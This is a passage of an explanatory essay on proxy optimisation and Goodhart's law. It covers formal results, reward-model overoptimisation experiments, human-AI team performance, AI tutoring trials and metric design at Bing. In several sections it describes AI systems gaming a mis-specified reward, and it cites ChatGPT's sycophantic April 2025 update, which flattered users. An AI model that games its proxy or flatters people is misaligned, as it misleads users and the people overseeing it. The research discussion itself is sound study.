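The proof relies on every feature using resources that the others need. If keeping an omitted feature requires none of these resources, optimising the proxy need not reduce it. The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best state available, as it would be if the omitted features hardly mattered.

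### A worked example

The philosopher Sven Neth examines their model with a simple example. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), supposes that people care about two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and that the true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Because of the powers of two, each extra unit of a feature requires twice the resources of the one before. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

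Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. The table follows one possible route from a starting point of (3, 3).

| Step | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Use the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Take one unit from *y* | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Take a second unit | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Take the last unit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step is a real improvement, because the starting point used only 16 of the 20 units of resources. After that, *x* can rise only if *y* falls. Giving up the first unit of *y* adds 0.42 to *x*, the second adds 0.17 and the third only 0.08. The system makes all three trades because losing *y* doesn't lower the proxy.

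If the starting point is (2, 2), which has a value of 4, the same optimisation still ends at 4.25, a slight improvement. Whether optimising an incomplete proxy does harm therefore depends partly on how good things were beforehand.

Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss. The *ideal loss* is how much worse the final state is than the best possible one, here about 2.40. It's worth giving up as much as that to find out the true value and maximise it instead. The *actual loss* is how much worse the final state is than the starting one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

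### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first, *compactness*, means roughly that states of the world that are too extreme in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last or requires giving up more of the other features. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

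Neth's example meets the first condition but not the second, because *y* cannot fall below zero. If *y* could fall as low as −10, maximising *x* would lower *y* to that limit. This would raise *x* only from 4.25 to 4.32, while the true value would drop to −5.68. With a floor of −100, *x* would be almost the same and the true value would be about −96.

Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of proxy failure. It is too weak, because it holds in his example even for the start at (2, 2), where optimisation does no harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, converting the true value to a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping every state in the same order, means compactness no longer holds, but maximising *x* still ends in the same poor state.

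He proposes two conditions to replace it:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

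The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't. In effect, Actual Balance assumes much of what a critic of a proxy would want to prove. It does identify the right question for a hospital or a software company to argue about, which is whether any gain in its metric would make up for losing the omitted quantity completely.

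These results concern the long run, as Neth acknowledges. They don't show how quickly the harm arrives, and a real organisation may change its target or run out of money before it does. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions.

### Whether a second measure helps

Adding a third feature, *z*, to Neth's example shows the effect of using another measure. This extension and its figures are not in his paper. The true value is now *x* + *y* + *z*, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. All three features start at 2.5, for a total of 7.5.

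| What the system maximises | *x* | *y* | *z* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| *x* + *y* | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| *x*, but *y* and *z* must not fall | 3.12 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

The second measure recovers more than half of the loss, but *z* still falls to zero and the result is worse than making no change. From a lower starting point of (2, 2, 2), worth 6, maximising *x* + *y* would be an improvement, but maximising *x* alone would still do harm.

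In the third row, *y* and *z* are guardrail metrics. The result is close to the best possible, even though the system tries to improve only one feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result, that a gain in the proxy is a gain in true value if the system can hold every omitted feature constant and the proxy values the measured ones correctly. But someone has to know what *y* and *z* are and notice if they fall.

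A proxy that includes every feature can still cause harm if its weights are wrong. In the two-feature example, if the proxy gives *x* four times the weight of *y*, optimising it leads to (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as the starting point of (3, 3). If it gives *x* nine times the weight, the result is (4.17, 1), which is worth 5.17.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that an AI system can end up in a state people would hate even if its proxy rewards every feature they value. For example, a system might run a restaurant on a fixed budget with a proxy that rewards both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. If the proxy sets a bad enough trade-off between them, the system can end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. The theorem shows that for any state in which no feature can rise unless another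 falls, some proxy that rewards every feature will lead there. It does not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

Another option is to change the proxy as the situation changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can repeatedly choose the two features for which a trade would currently help most and least, and have the system trade between them while everything else stays constant. This eventually reaches the best state. Neth objects that the person would have to be able to measure every feature and its current importance, and would then have little need for a proxy.

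### Four types of Goodhart effect

Optimising a proxy can sacrifice the features it omits, but proxies can also fail in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure, which often occur together.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates are rarely the best players. If a score is the sum of real ability and random noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores 10 points above average has an expected ability only 5 points above average. An employer can allow for this by expecting less of top scorers. Higher scores still indicate better candidates on average, so this kind of noise makes selection less effective than the scores suggest, but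 not harmful.

*Extremal* effects arise when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, a wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Anyone who used it to estimate storm damage would get too low a figure for the worst storms. Unlike noise, this kind of failure can appear suddenly, and data from the normal range may not reveal it.

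*Causal* effects happen when someone acts on the proxy and changes its relationship to the goal. An engineer might use measurements of wind speed to plan a wind farm, but if she builds enough turbines they will slow the wind. The heart drugs in the CAST trial partly fit this type. Premature beats could be a sign of damaged heart muscle, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. That would explain why the drugs didn't save lives, but not why they killed people.

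*Adversarial* effects come from other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Campbell's law describes another adversarial effect, in which people corrupt a measure because someone else uses it to make decisions.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study the mistake of rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. This mistake is closely related to the causal type. In their example, an agent must lose 1 point in an unpleasant intermediate step to reach a valuable goal. It then has to wait a long time for another chance.

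Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait for it averages 1,000 turns. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a turn. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate step 5 points, an agent can collect 5 points every turn by staying there, but its true score falls by 1 point every turn, the worst possible result. The proof covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a goal is hard to reach often and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

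### Rare large errors

Noise is harmless in the basketball example because very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses what happens when a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has a weak effect. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The very highest scores then mostly reflect errors, even though moderately high scores mostly reflect real quality.

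An invented example shows how this turns a good measure into a bad one. A publisher uses software to pick the best manuscript from a pile. The manuscripts' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The software scores them exactly right, except for 1 in 10,000, to which it wrongly adds between 1,000 and 1,000,000 points.

| Manuscripts in the pile | Average true quality of the one with the top score |
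|---|---|
| 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 50 |

With a small pile, the software is unlikely to make an error, and having more manuscripts to choose from helps. When the pile is very large, the top score almost certainly comes from an error, and the publisher would do about as well by picking at random. The software is equally accurate in every row, and a test on 100 manuscripts would probably find no mistakes.

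Facebook's engagement scores had roughly this shape, with a few reaching a billion. It's hard to believe that those posts were millions of times more meaningful than the average one.

Cross and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, which it can set in four ways. The values it assigns match people's for three of the settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. If it picks the setting with the highest value, it will cause the crash.

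They prove that in a continuous world no test of average agreement, however strict, can exclude every proxy of this kind, because a proxy could match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. They admit that such a proxy isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. But they don't estimate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic one.

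### Over-optimising a reward model

A preference model that supplies the score for training a chatbot is also called a *reward model*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising too far against one. The chatbots of the time were based on GPT-3, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the experiment still clearly demonstrates proxy failure.

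Having people judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers, all at OpenAI, used a large reward model in their place and called its output the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model generated *n* answers and the smaller reward model selected the one it scored highest.

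With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller reward model generally continued to rise. Let *d* be the distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). The change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

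Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks when *d* is α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but was over-optimised by about the same amount. The commonly used penalty for moving too far from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that periodically collecting new preferences and training a new reward model should correct the later damage, but not the effect of ordinary noise.

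Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Normally distributed noise would have slowed the gold score's rise but would never have made it drop.

The experiment's gold score came from a model, so the results also don't cover any difference between what people say they prefer and what is good for them. That difference was central to ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025.

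Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the peak, the point where optimisation turns harmful, because developers can't describe the gap between their proxy and their intentions mathematically. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict the peak in their experiment, but they could fit their curves to gold scores, which a developer outside the laboratory wouldn't have. The argument that prediction is difficult is therefore well supported. Maier and colleagues' further claim, that severe failure is plausibly the default, is less certain because it depends on what the unknown errors are like.

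### Using several proxies at once

One way to protect against a faulty proxy is to use several and require good results on all of them. Neth mentions this as an existing technique in machine learning, where developers call a group of reward models an *ensemble*.

Adding a second measure can work very well against independent errors. Suppose the publisher buys a second program that also overrates 1 manuscript in 10,000, but independently of the first, and ranks each manuscript by the lower of its two scores. Both programs will overrate only 1 manuscript in 100 million. Even in a pile of 100,000, the top-ranked manuscript will almost always be excellent.

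If both programs learned from the same flawed examples, they may overrate the same manuscripts, in which case the second program adds nothing. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern that real reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. An ensemble also doesn't help with a feature that none of its members measures, so *z* could still fall to zero under a hundred different measures of *x* and *y*.

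Manheim and Garrabrant say briefly that systems with several metrics behave much like systems with one. The dangers are indeed similar, but a well-chosen extra metric, such as the measure of illness in the hospital algorithm, helps more than they suggest. OpenAI's A/B test was a poor addition because it left out the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings.

### How well the cases fit

The six cases fit these explanations unevenly.

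| Case | Closest mechanism | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Spending depends on access to care as well as illness | Partial |
| Facebook's feed | Omitted features compete for limited attention, and publishers adapt | Good |
| ChatGPT update | Too much weight on approval | Fairly good |
| Polyp detection | The tool may raise the detection rate without preventing cancer | Uncertain |
| AI scribes | Costs fall on people outside the stated goal | Poor |
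| Coding tools | Employees inflate token counts, and output competes with review | Good for tokens, uncertain for pull requests |

Facebook's feed is the closest match to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a post near the top takes attention from the posts below it. But the model does not cover adversarial effects like the one the Polish party described when it said it had made its posts more negative. The effect was adversarial even if the party only wanted more readers.

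The ChatGPT update resembles Gao and colleagues' experiment, since training on a score made the model worse in a way the score did not measure. But OpenAI has not published a curve showing quality rising and then falling. Its explanation, that a new signal weakened the one that had limited sycophancy, is closer to the example of badly chosen weights. A developer would fix that problem by changing the weights, but would fix too much optimisation by training less.

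The hospital algorithm fits less well because it selected patients without changing their health. Places in the programme were limited, so choosing an expensive patient could exclude a sicker one, but nothing pushed illness or health to an extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of the regressional type in which something besides the goal also affects the measure, as access to care affected spending. But access differed consistently between groups of patients, so neither more data nor lower expectations of the top scorers would have removed the difference.

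Token leaderboards for coding tools are a modern version of the cobra story, if the accounts from Amazon employees are accurate. Counting pull requests resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of competing tasks, since time spent writing code can't be spent reviewing it. But the company that doubled its output saw no clear fall in quality, and in the larger GitHub study releases rose too, though by much less than the amount of code. So far, these output measures look more like weak proxies than harmful ones.

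Polyp detection may turn out to be an example of causal failure, if raising the detection rate with software doesn't prevent cancers. If it does prevent them, the detection rate is a good proxy. None of the mechanisms explains deskilling well. If deskilling is real, endoscopists lose skill because they stop practising, not because the software diverts resources to something else.

AI scribes fit this argument least well. A doctor can finish her notes sooner without raising anyone's bill, so the stated goal and the side effect don't have to compete. The argument fits better if the clinic's real headline metric is revenue, because a patient, an employer or a taxpayer pays every extra dollar the clinic earns from the same appointment, and the metric doesn't count that cost.

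## What changes when a person and a tool work together

When a person checks a tool's output before anyone uses it, the tool's accuracy becomes a proxy for how well the two perform together, because it doesn't measure whether the person can tell when the tool is wrong.

### Accuracy and joint performance

Suppose a clerk uses software to read the totals on 100 invoices. Tool A gets 90 right, but its ten errors look like ordinary amounts and she catches only one. Tool B gets 85 right, and nearly all its errors are on handwritten invoices. She learns to check those herself and catches 12 of the 15 errors.

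| | Right before her check | Errors she catches | Right after her check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 1 of 10 | 91 |
| Tool B | 85 | 12 of 15 | 97 |

A company that tested only the software would buy Tool A. The example assumes that the clerk never changes a correct total. If she wrongly changed ten of Tool B's correct totals, the final count would be 87 and Tool A would be the better choice.

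Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested a similar idea with an online game. Paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Accepting its advice earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead use a method that was always right but earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust it.

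Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the updated AI made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and these workers did better. For others, it also got wrong some objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than they would have without the update because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their results later stabilized, so part of the harm was temporary.

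Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem. The researchers trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall, but it was right on only 40 percent of the cases the first had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried training a tool for joint performance directly. In their model, a person either accepts the tool's answer or does the task herself. A correct decision is worth 1 point, a mistake costs β points and doing the task herself costs λ points of effort. If her own accuracy is *a*, she should accept the tool's answer when its confidence is at least:

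*a* − λ/(1 + β)

The threshold is 75 percent for a person who is always right when λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The tool's accuracy on answers below that threshold doesn't matter, because she ignores them. Engineers can therefore give up accuracy on them to improve the answers she relies on.

On artificial data built to show the effect, this training cut the tool's accuracy from 85.8 to 69.3 percent but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. It failed on the four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. There it mostly raised the expected payoff, which the researchers calculated from the tool's stated confidence, but lowered the payoff from actual decisions. For reoffending and one of the credit datasets, that payoff fell to exactly 0.5, what a person who made no mistakes would earn by ignoring the tool. The argument against relying on accuracy alone is sound, but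 expected payoff was also an imperfect proxy.

### Comparing the pair with its better half

Many experiments show that AI helps people perform better, but fewer test whether the AI would have done better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, whether people or AI, by 0.23.

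The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, working with AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments gave people equally accurate AI advice on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
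| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. More capable AI has apparently not removed this shortfall, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

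The 2026 analysis partly revises the 2024 one. The earlier analysis found no clear difference when the AI explained its advice, but the newer one linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. These are correlations across very different experiments. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

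Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone only if they usually settle their disagreements correctly, whichever side they take. When the final decision sides with the person, the person must be right more often than not, and the same must be true when it sides with the AI. The proof assumes that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the two agree.

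They applied this framework to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
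| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the last three rows, clinicians working with the AI did better than either did alone. These are also the only rows where clinicians alone beat the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the other four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own data suggest a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice kept their wrong answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, or about two thirds. Those who were right at first and then saw wrong advice switched to it in 169 of 1,188 cases, or about one in seven. The pairs lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made clinicians reluctant to change it. All four studies used simulated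 AI, so clinicians might behave differently with a real tool.

A person and a tool can outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model did about 10 percent better than people alone or the model alone, whichever was better. A conventional planning method supplied the first recommendation in every case.

A shortfall does not always mean that an organisation should remove the person. The law may require a person to be involved, and the researchers in these experiments scored only what they chose to measure. For example, if they measured only accuracy, someone who rejected a correct prediction to protect a patient's privacy would lower the score.

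### Building human trade-offs into training

Missing a case of pneumonia can be fatal, while a false alarm may mean only another test. Engineers often account for such differences by adjusting the *loss*, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to give errors on pneumonia cases 99 times the weight.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a model with 99-to-1 weights can backfire. Their models did better when the researchers trained them without the weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards, even when the results were scored using those weights.

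Their explanation is that training has to accomplish two things. The model has to learn to distinguish healthy from sick patients, and it has to choose what to report given the cost of each error. The weights produce the right choice but weaken the incentive to learn. If the true probability of pneumonia is *q*, the best prediction under 99-to-1 weights is:

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

| True probability of pneumonia | Best weighted prediction |
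|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

A patient with a 10 percent risk and one with a 90 percent risk should both get a very high prediction, so training does little to teach the model to tell them apart. The alternative is to train the model to estimate the true probability, then apply the formula to that estimate. The final prediction is just as cautious, but training does more to teach the model the difference between the patients.

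The researchers tested both methods on chest X-rays and on standard sets of small photographs, with five training runs for each. The table shows the average loss after applying the weights, so lower is better.

| What received extra weight | Weights in training | Adjustment afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
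| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Photographs of cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Photographs of maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The benefit was smaller for final classifications, which matter more to patients. The study's measure of how useful these classifications were rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. A better probability estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold for a different diagnosis.

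Human trade-offs still mattered, since models trained without weights did worse than weighted ones unless someone adjusted their predictions afterwards. Here the objective was correct and the harm came from using it at the wrong stage, whereas the hospital cost algorithm had the wrong target. The results cover only classification, and Autor and colleagues leave interactive systems to later research.

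### Choosing what to predict

People also have to decide what a model should predict, and new software lets them test many possible targets within minutes. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) examines how this rapid testing affects their choices.

The researchers recruited 48 students who had some training in machine learning. Participants had to choose a target for a model that would identify students whose mental health or grades had suffered during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could choose one of ten survey answers or combine two, which gave 55 possible targets. The software immediately showed each model's *sensitivity*, the share of target cases it found. The researchers asked participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal, without saying which mattered more.

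Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One version made no recommendations, and the other three ranked targets by sensitivity, by relevance, or by both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each target with the goal.

Participants who saw no recommendations, or only rankings by sensitivity, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards easier ones as the results came in. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias".

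Showing relevance scores reduced the bias considerably. Average relevance was more than one standard deviation higher with either version that showed them. Ranking by both measures also saved effort, since participants examined 8.5 different targets on average, compared with 14.8 without recommendations.

This result is partly circular, because participants who saw the relevance scores naturally chose higher-scoring targets. But the pattern was the same when the researchers measured relevance from participants' own judgments. Experienced professionals might behave differently, since they may know more about which targets are useful.

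Choosing a less relevant target can be reasonable. Doctors would like to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 12 hours in advance. If the early signs are too faint, a reliable warning three hours in advance may help more patients. The danger is that people give up relevance without noticing. Participants rated their final targets as moderately relevant whichever version they had used, which suggests that some did not notice.

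### Surrogation

A manager who wants satisfied customers may start to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler introduced the term *surrogation* for this kind of mistake.

In a 2012 study, managers tended to follow a measure even when doing so worked against the strategy it represented. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency, but it remained without that pay, and even when favouring the measure cost the managers money. Basing pay on several measures of the strategy reduced the additional effect of pay. A fixed wage can solve Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of competing tasks, but it may not be enough for a manager who has come to mistake the measure for the goal.

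Paul Black and colleagues later found that simply giving managers a measure could produce surrogation, even without pay tied to the measure and even when the researchers told managers that it was no more or less important than others. Adding a number to a dashboard can therefore change what people pay attention to, even if nobody sets a target for it. Choi and colleagues found that letting managers help select the strategy was a partial remedy. Merely taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect.

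Some executives deliberately encourage surrogation, in which people treat measures as the strategy itself. In a field study of 27 managers, senior staff had designed dashboards to have this effect, and operational managers thought it improved performance. Encouraging surrogation may be reasonable when the measures are good, but the managers' impressions don't show that performance improved.

Surrogation could also explain participants' choices in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, but the evidence is indirect. Some participants may instead have knowingly accepted a less relevant target in return for a better model.

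### Ability without the tool

A clerk who will always have the software can be judged by how well she works with it. But a school wants pupils to learn mathematics they can use without help, and the number of practice problems they solve with AI is only a proxy for that learning.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the difference in a randomised trial with 839 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with ordinary access to GPT-4, some with a version instructed to act as a tutor and withhold direct answers, and some without AI. All later took an exam without AI.

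According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the exam. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. A school that looked only at practice results would have concluded that GPT-4 helped students learn.

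Students who used the tutor version scored only 0.01 standard deviations below those who practised without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards reduced the harm but did not produce a learning gain. The trial therefore supports withholding direct answers as a way to reduce harm.

Other trials have found learning gains. The same paper describes a study by Kestin and colleagues in which university physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit from AI tools designed by instructors. These results count strongly against the claim that AI help always harms learning.

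Kestin and colleagues' results with a physics tutor don't contradict the Turkish trial, because the tools and comparisons were different. Turkish students using ordinary GPT-4 could ask it for answers, while the physics tutor was designed to teach. The physics study compared the tutor with a class, whereas the Turkish control group practised alone. The most plausible common explanation is that students learn more when the tool leaves them with work to do. A direct test would vary only how much work the tool leaves them, keeping the subject, students and exam the same.

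When learning is measured also matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an exploratory randomised trial using LearnLM, an AI model adapted for teaching, at five British secondary schools. The researchers measured immediate signs of learning and acknowledged that longer-term effects would need a different kind of study. They recommend giving each student one type of support for several months and testing what they have learned with independent exams.

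*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. It analyses existing records from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform and has an interest in students doing the exercises themselves.

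Trials with students can't show whether experienced workers lose skills. A student who gets too much help may never learn to solve a problem, whereas the endoscopists in the Polish study had practised for decades before using AI. Relearning a neglected skill may also be easier than learning it for the first time.

Workers who lose their unaided skill can also perform worse with the tool. The invoice clerk catches Tool B's errors because she can read handwriting herself. If she got out of practice and caught only 5 of the 15 errors, the final count would fall from 97 to 90, below the 91 she would get with Tool A. A trial in her first month would not show this. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that their averages don't show how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

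## How to find side effects that the headline metric hides

The invoice clerk's employer could test her again after a year to find out whether she can still read handwriting, but only if someone planned the test. Evidence of a side effect is often easy to collect, but nobody collects it because the headline metric looks good.

### Before launch

The easiest method is for people to write down, before they have results to defend, whom the system will affect and what its headline metric leaves out. This needs no data. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) recommends asking whose goals count and what the measurements don't capture, then holding a *pre-mortem*, in which the people planning a project imagine that it has already failed and work out how.

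A clinic about to buy an AI scribe might produce a list like this one, with invented thresholds:

| Who could lose | What could get worse | What would count as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Accuracy of the notes | More than 1 note in 200 has a wrong drug or dose |
| Patients and insurers who pay the bills | Price of an ordinary visit | The average bill rises by 1% with no change in care |
| Trainee doctors | Ability to write a note unaided | Scores on an unaided note fall by 5% |
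| The next doctor to see the patient | Time spent reading | Notes are 25% longer |

The last column is important because people who like a tool can find reasons to excuse a bad result once they have seen it.

A pre-mortem lists only the harms that somebody imagines. One held in the 1980s probably wouldn't have explained how the heart drugs in CAST would kill people, since the investigators couldn't explain it afterwards. But anyone could have listed "deaths" without knowing the cause. So it makes sense to include a few broad outcomes, such as deaths, resignations or lost customers, alongside the specific worries.

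Manheim warns that people often run pre-mortems badly, and that adding a rule for every imagined failure can do harm. For example, a school that measures classroom hours may discourage teachers from planning lessons. If it then also requires set hours for planning and consulting colleagues, teachers can no longer choose what would most help their pupils.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

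A trial can only find effects on what it measures. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a software fault gave some users very poor search results. Distinct searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives judged progress by share of searches and revenue, so the fault looked like a great success by their main measures.

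Users searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more useful relative to the search results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

They explain the problem by splitting the number of searches in a month into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

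A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two parts can respond to a change. Satisfied users should come back for more sessions but need fewer searches in each. The total mixes a good sign with a bad one, as these invented figures show:

| | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per user |
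|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor results, first month | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Poor results, after users start to leave | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |

An experiment that ended after a month would report a 10 percent gain, although the eventual effect is a 12 percent loss.

Bing's researchers call the measure that decides whether a change succeeds the *overall evaluation criterion*, or OEC. It can be a single number or a weighted combination. A good OEC responds within a short experiment but also predicts long-term value. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its OEC. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu add that Bing weighs revenue against user-experience measures, because a company that looked only at revenue might cover the site with advertisements.

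Searches per session is harder to use. A fall can mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up, so it counts as an improvement only if they completed their task.

An OEC is still a proxy, and its weights can be wrong, as Facebook's score for meaningful interactions showed.

### Guardrail metrics

Guardrail metrics are not part of the score, which avoids some arguments about weights. Adrian Colyer (2017) notes in *A dirty dozen*, his summary of a Microsoft paper, that page load time is a guardrail metric for Bing and the MSN website.

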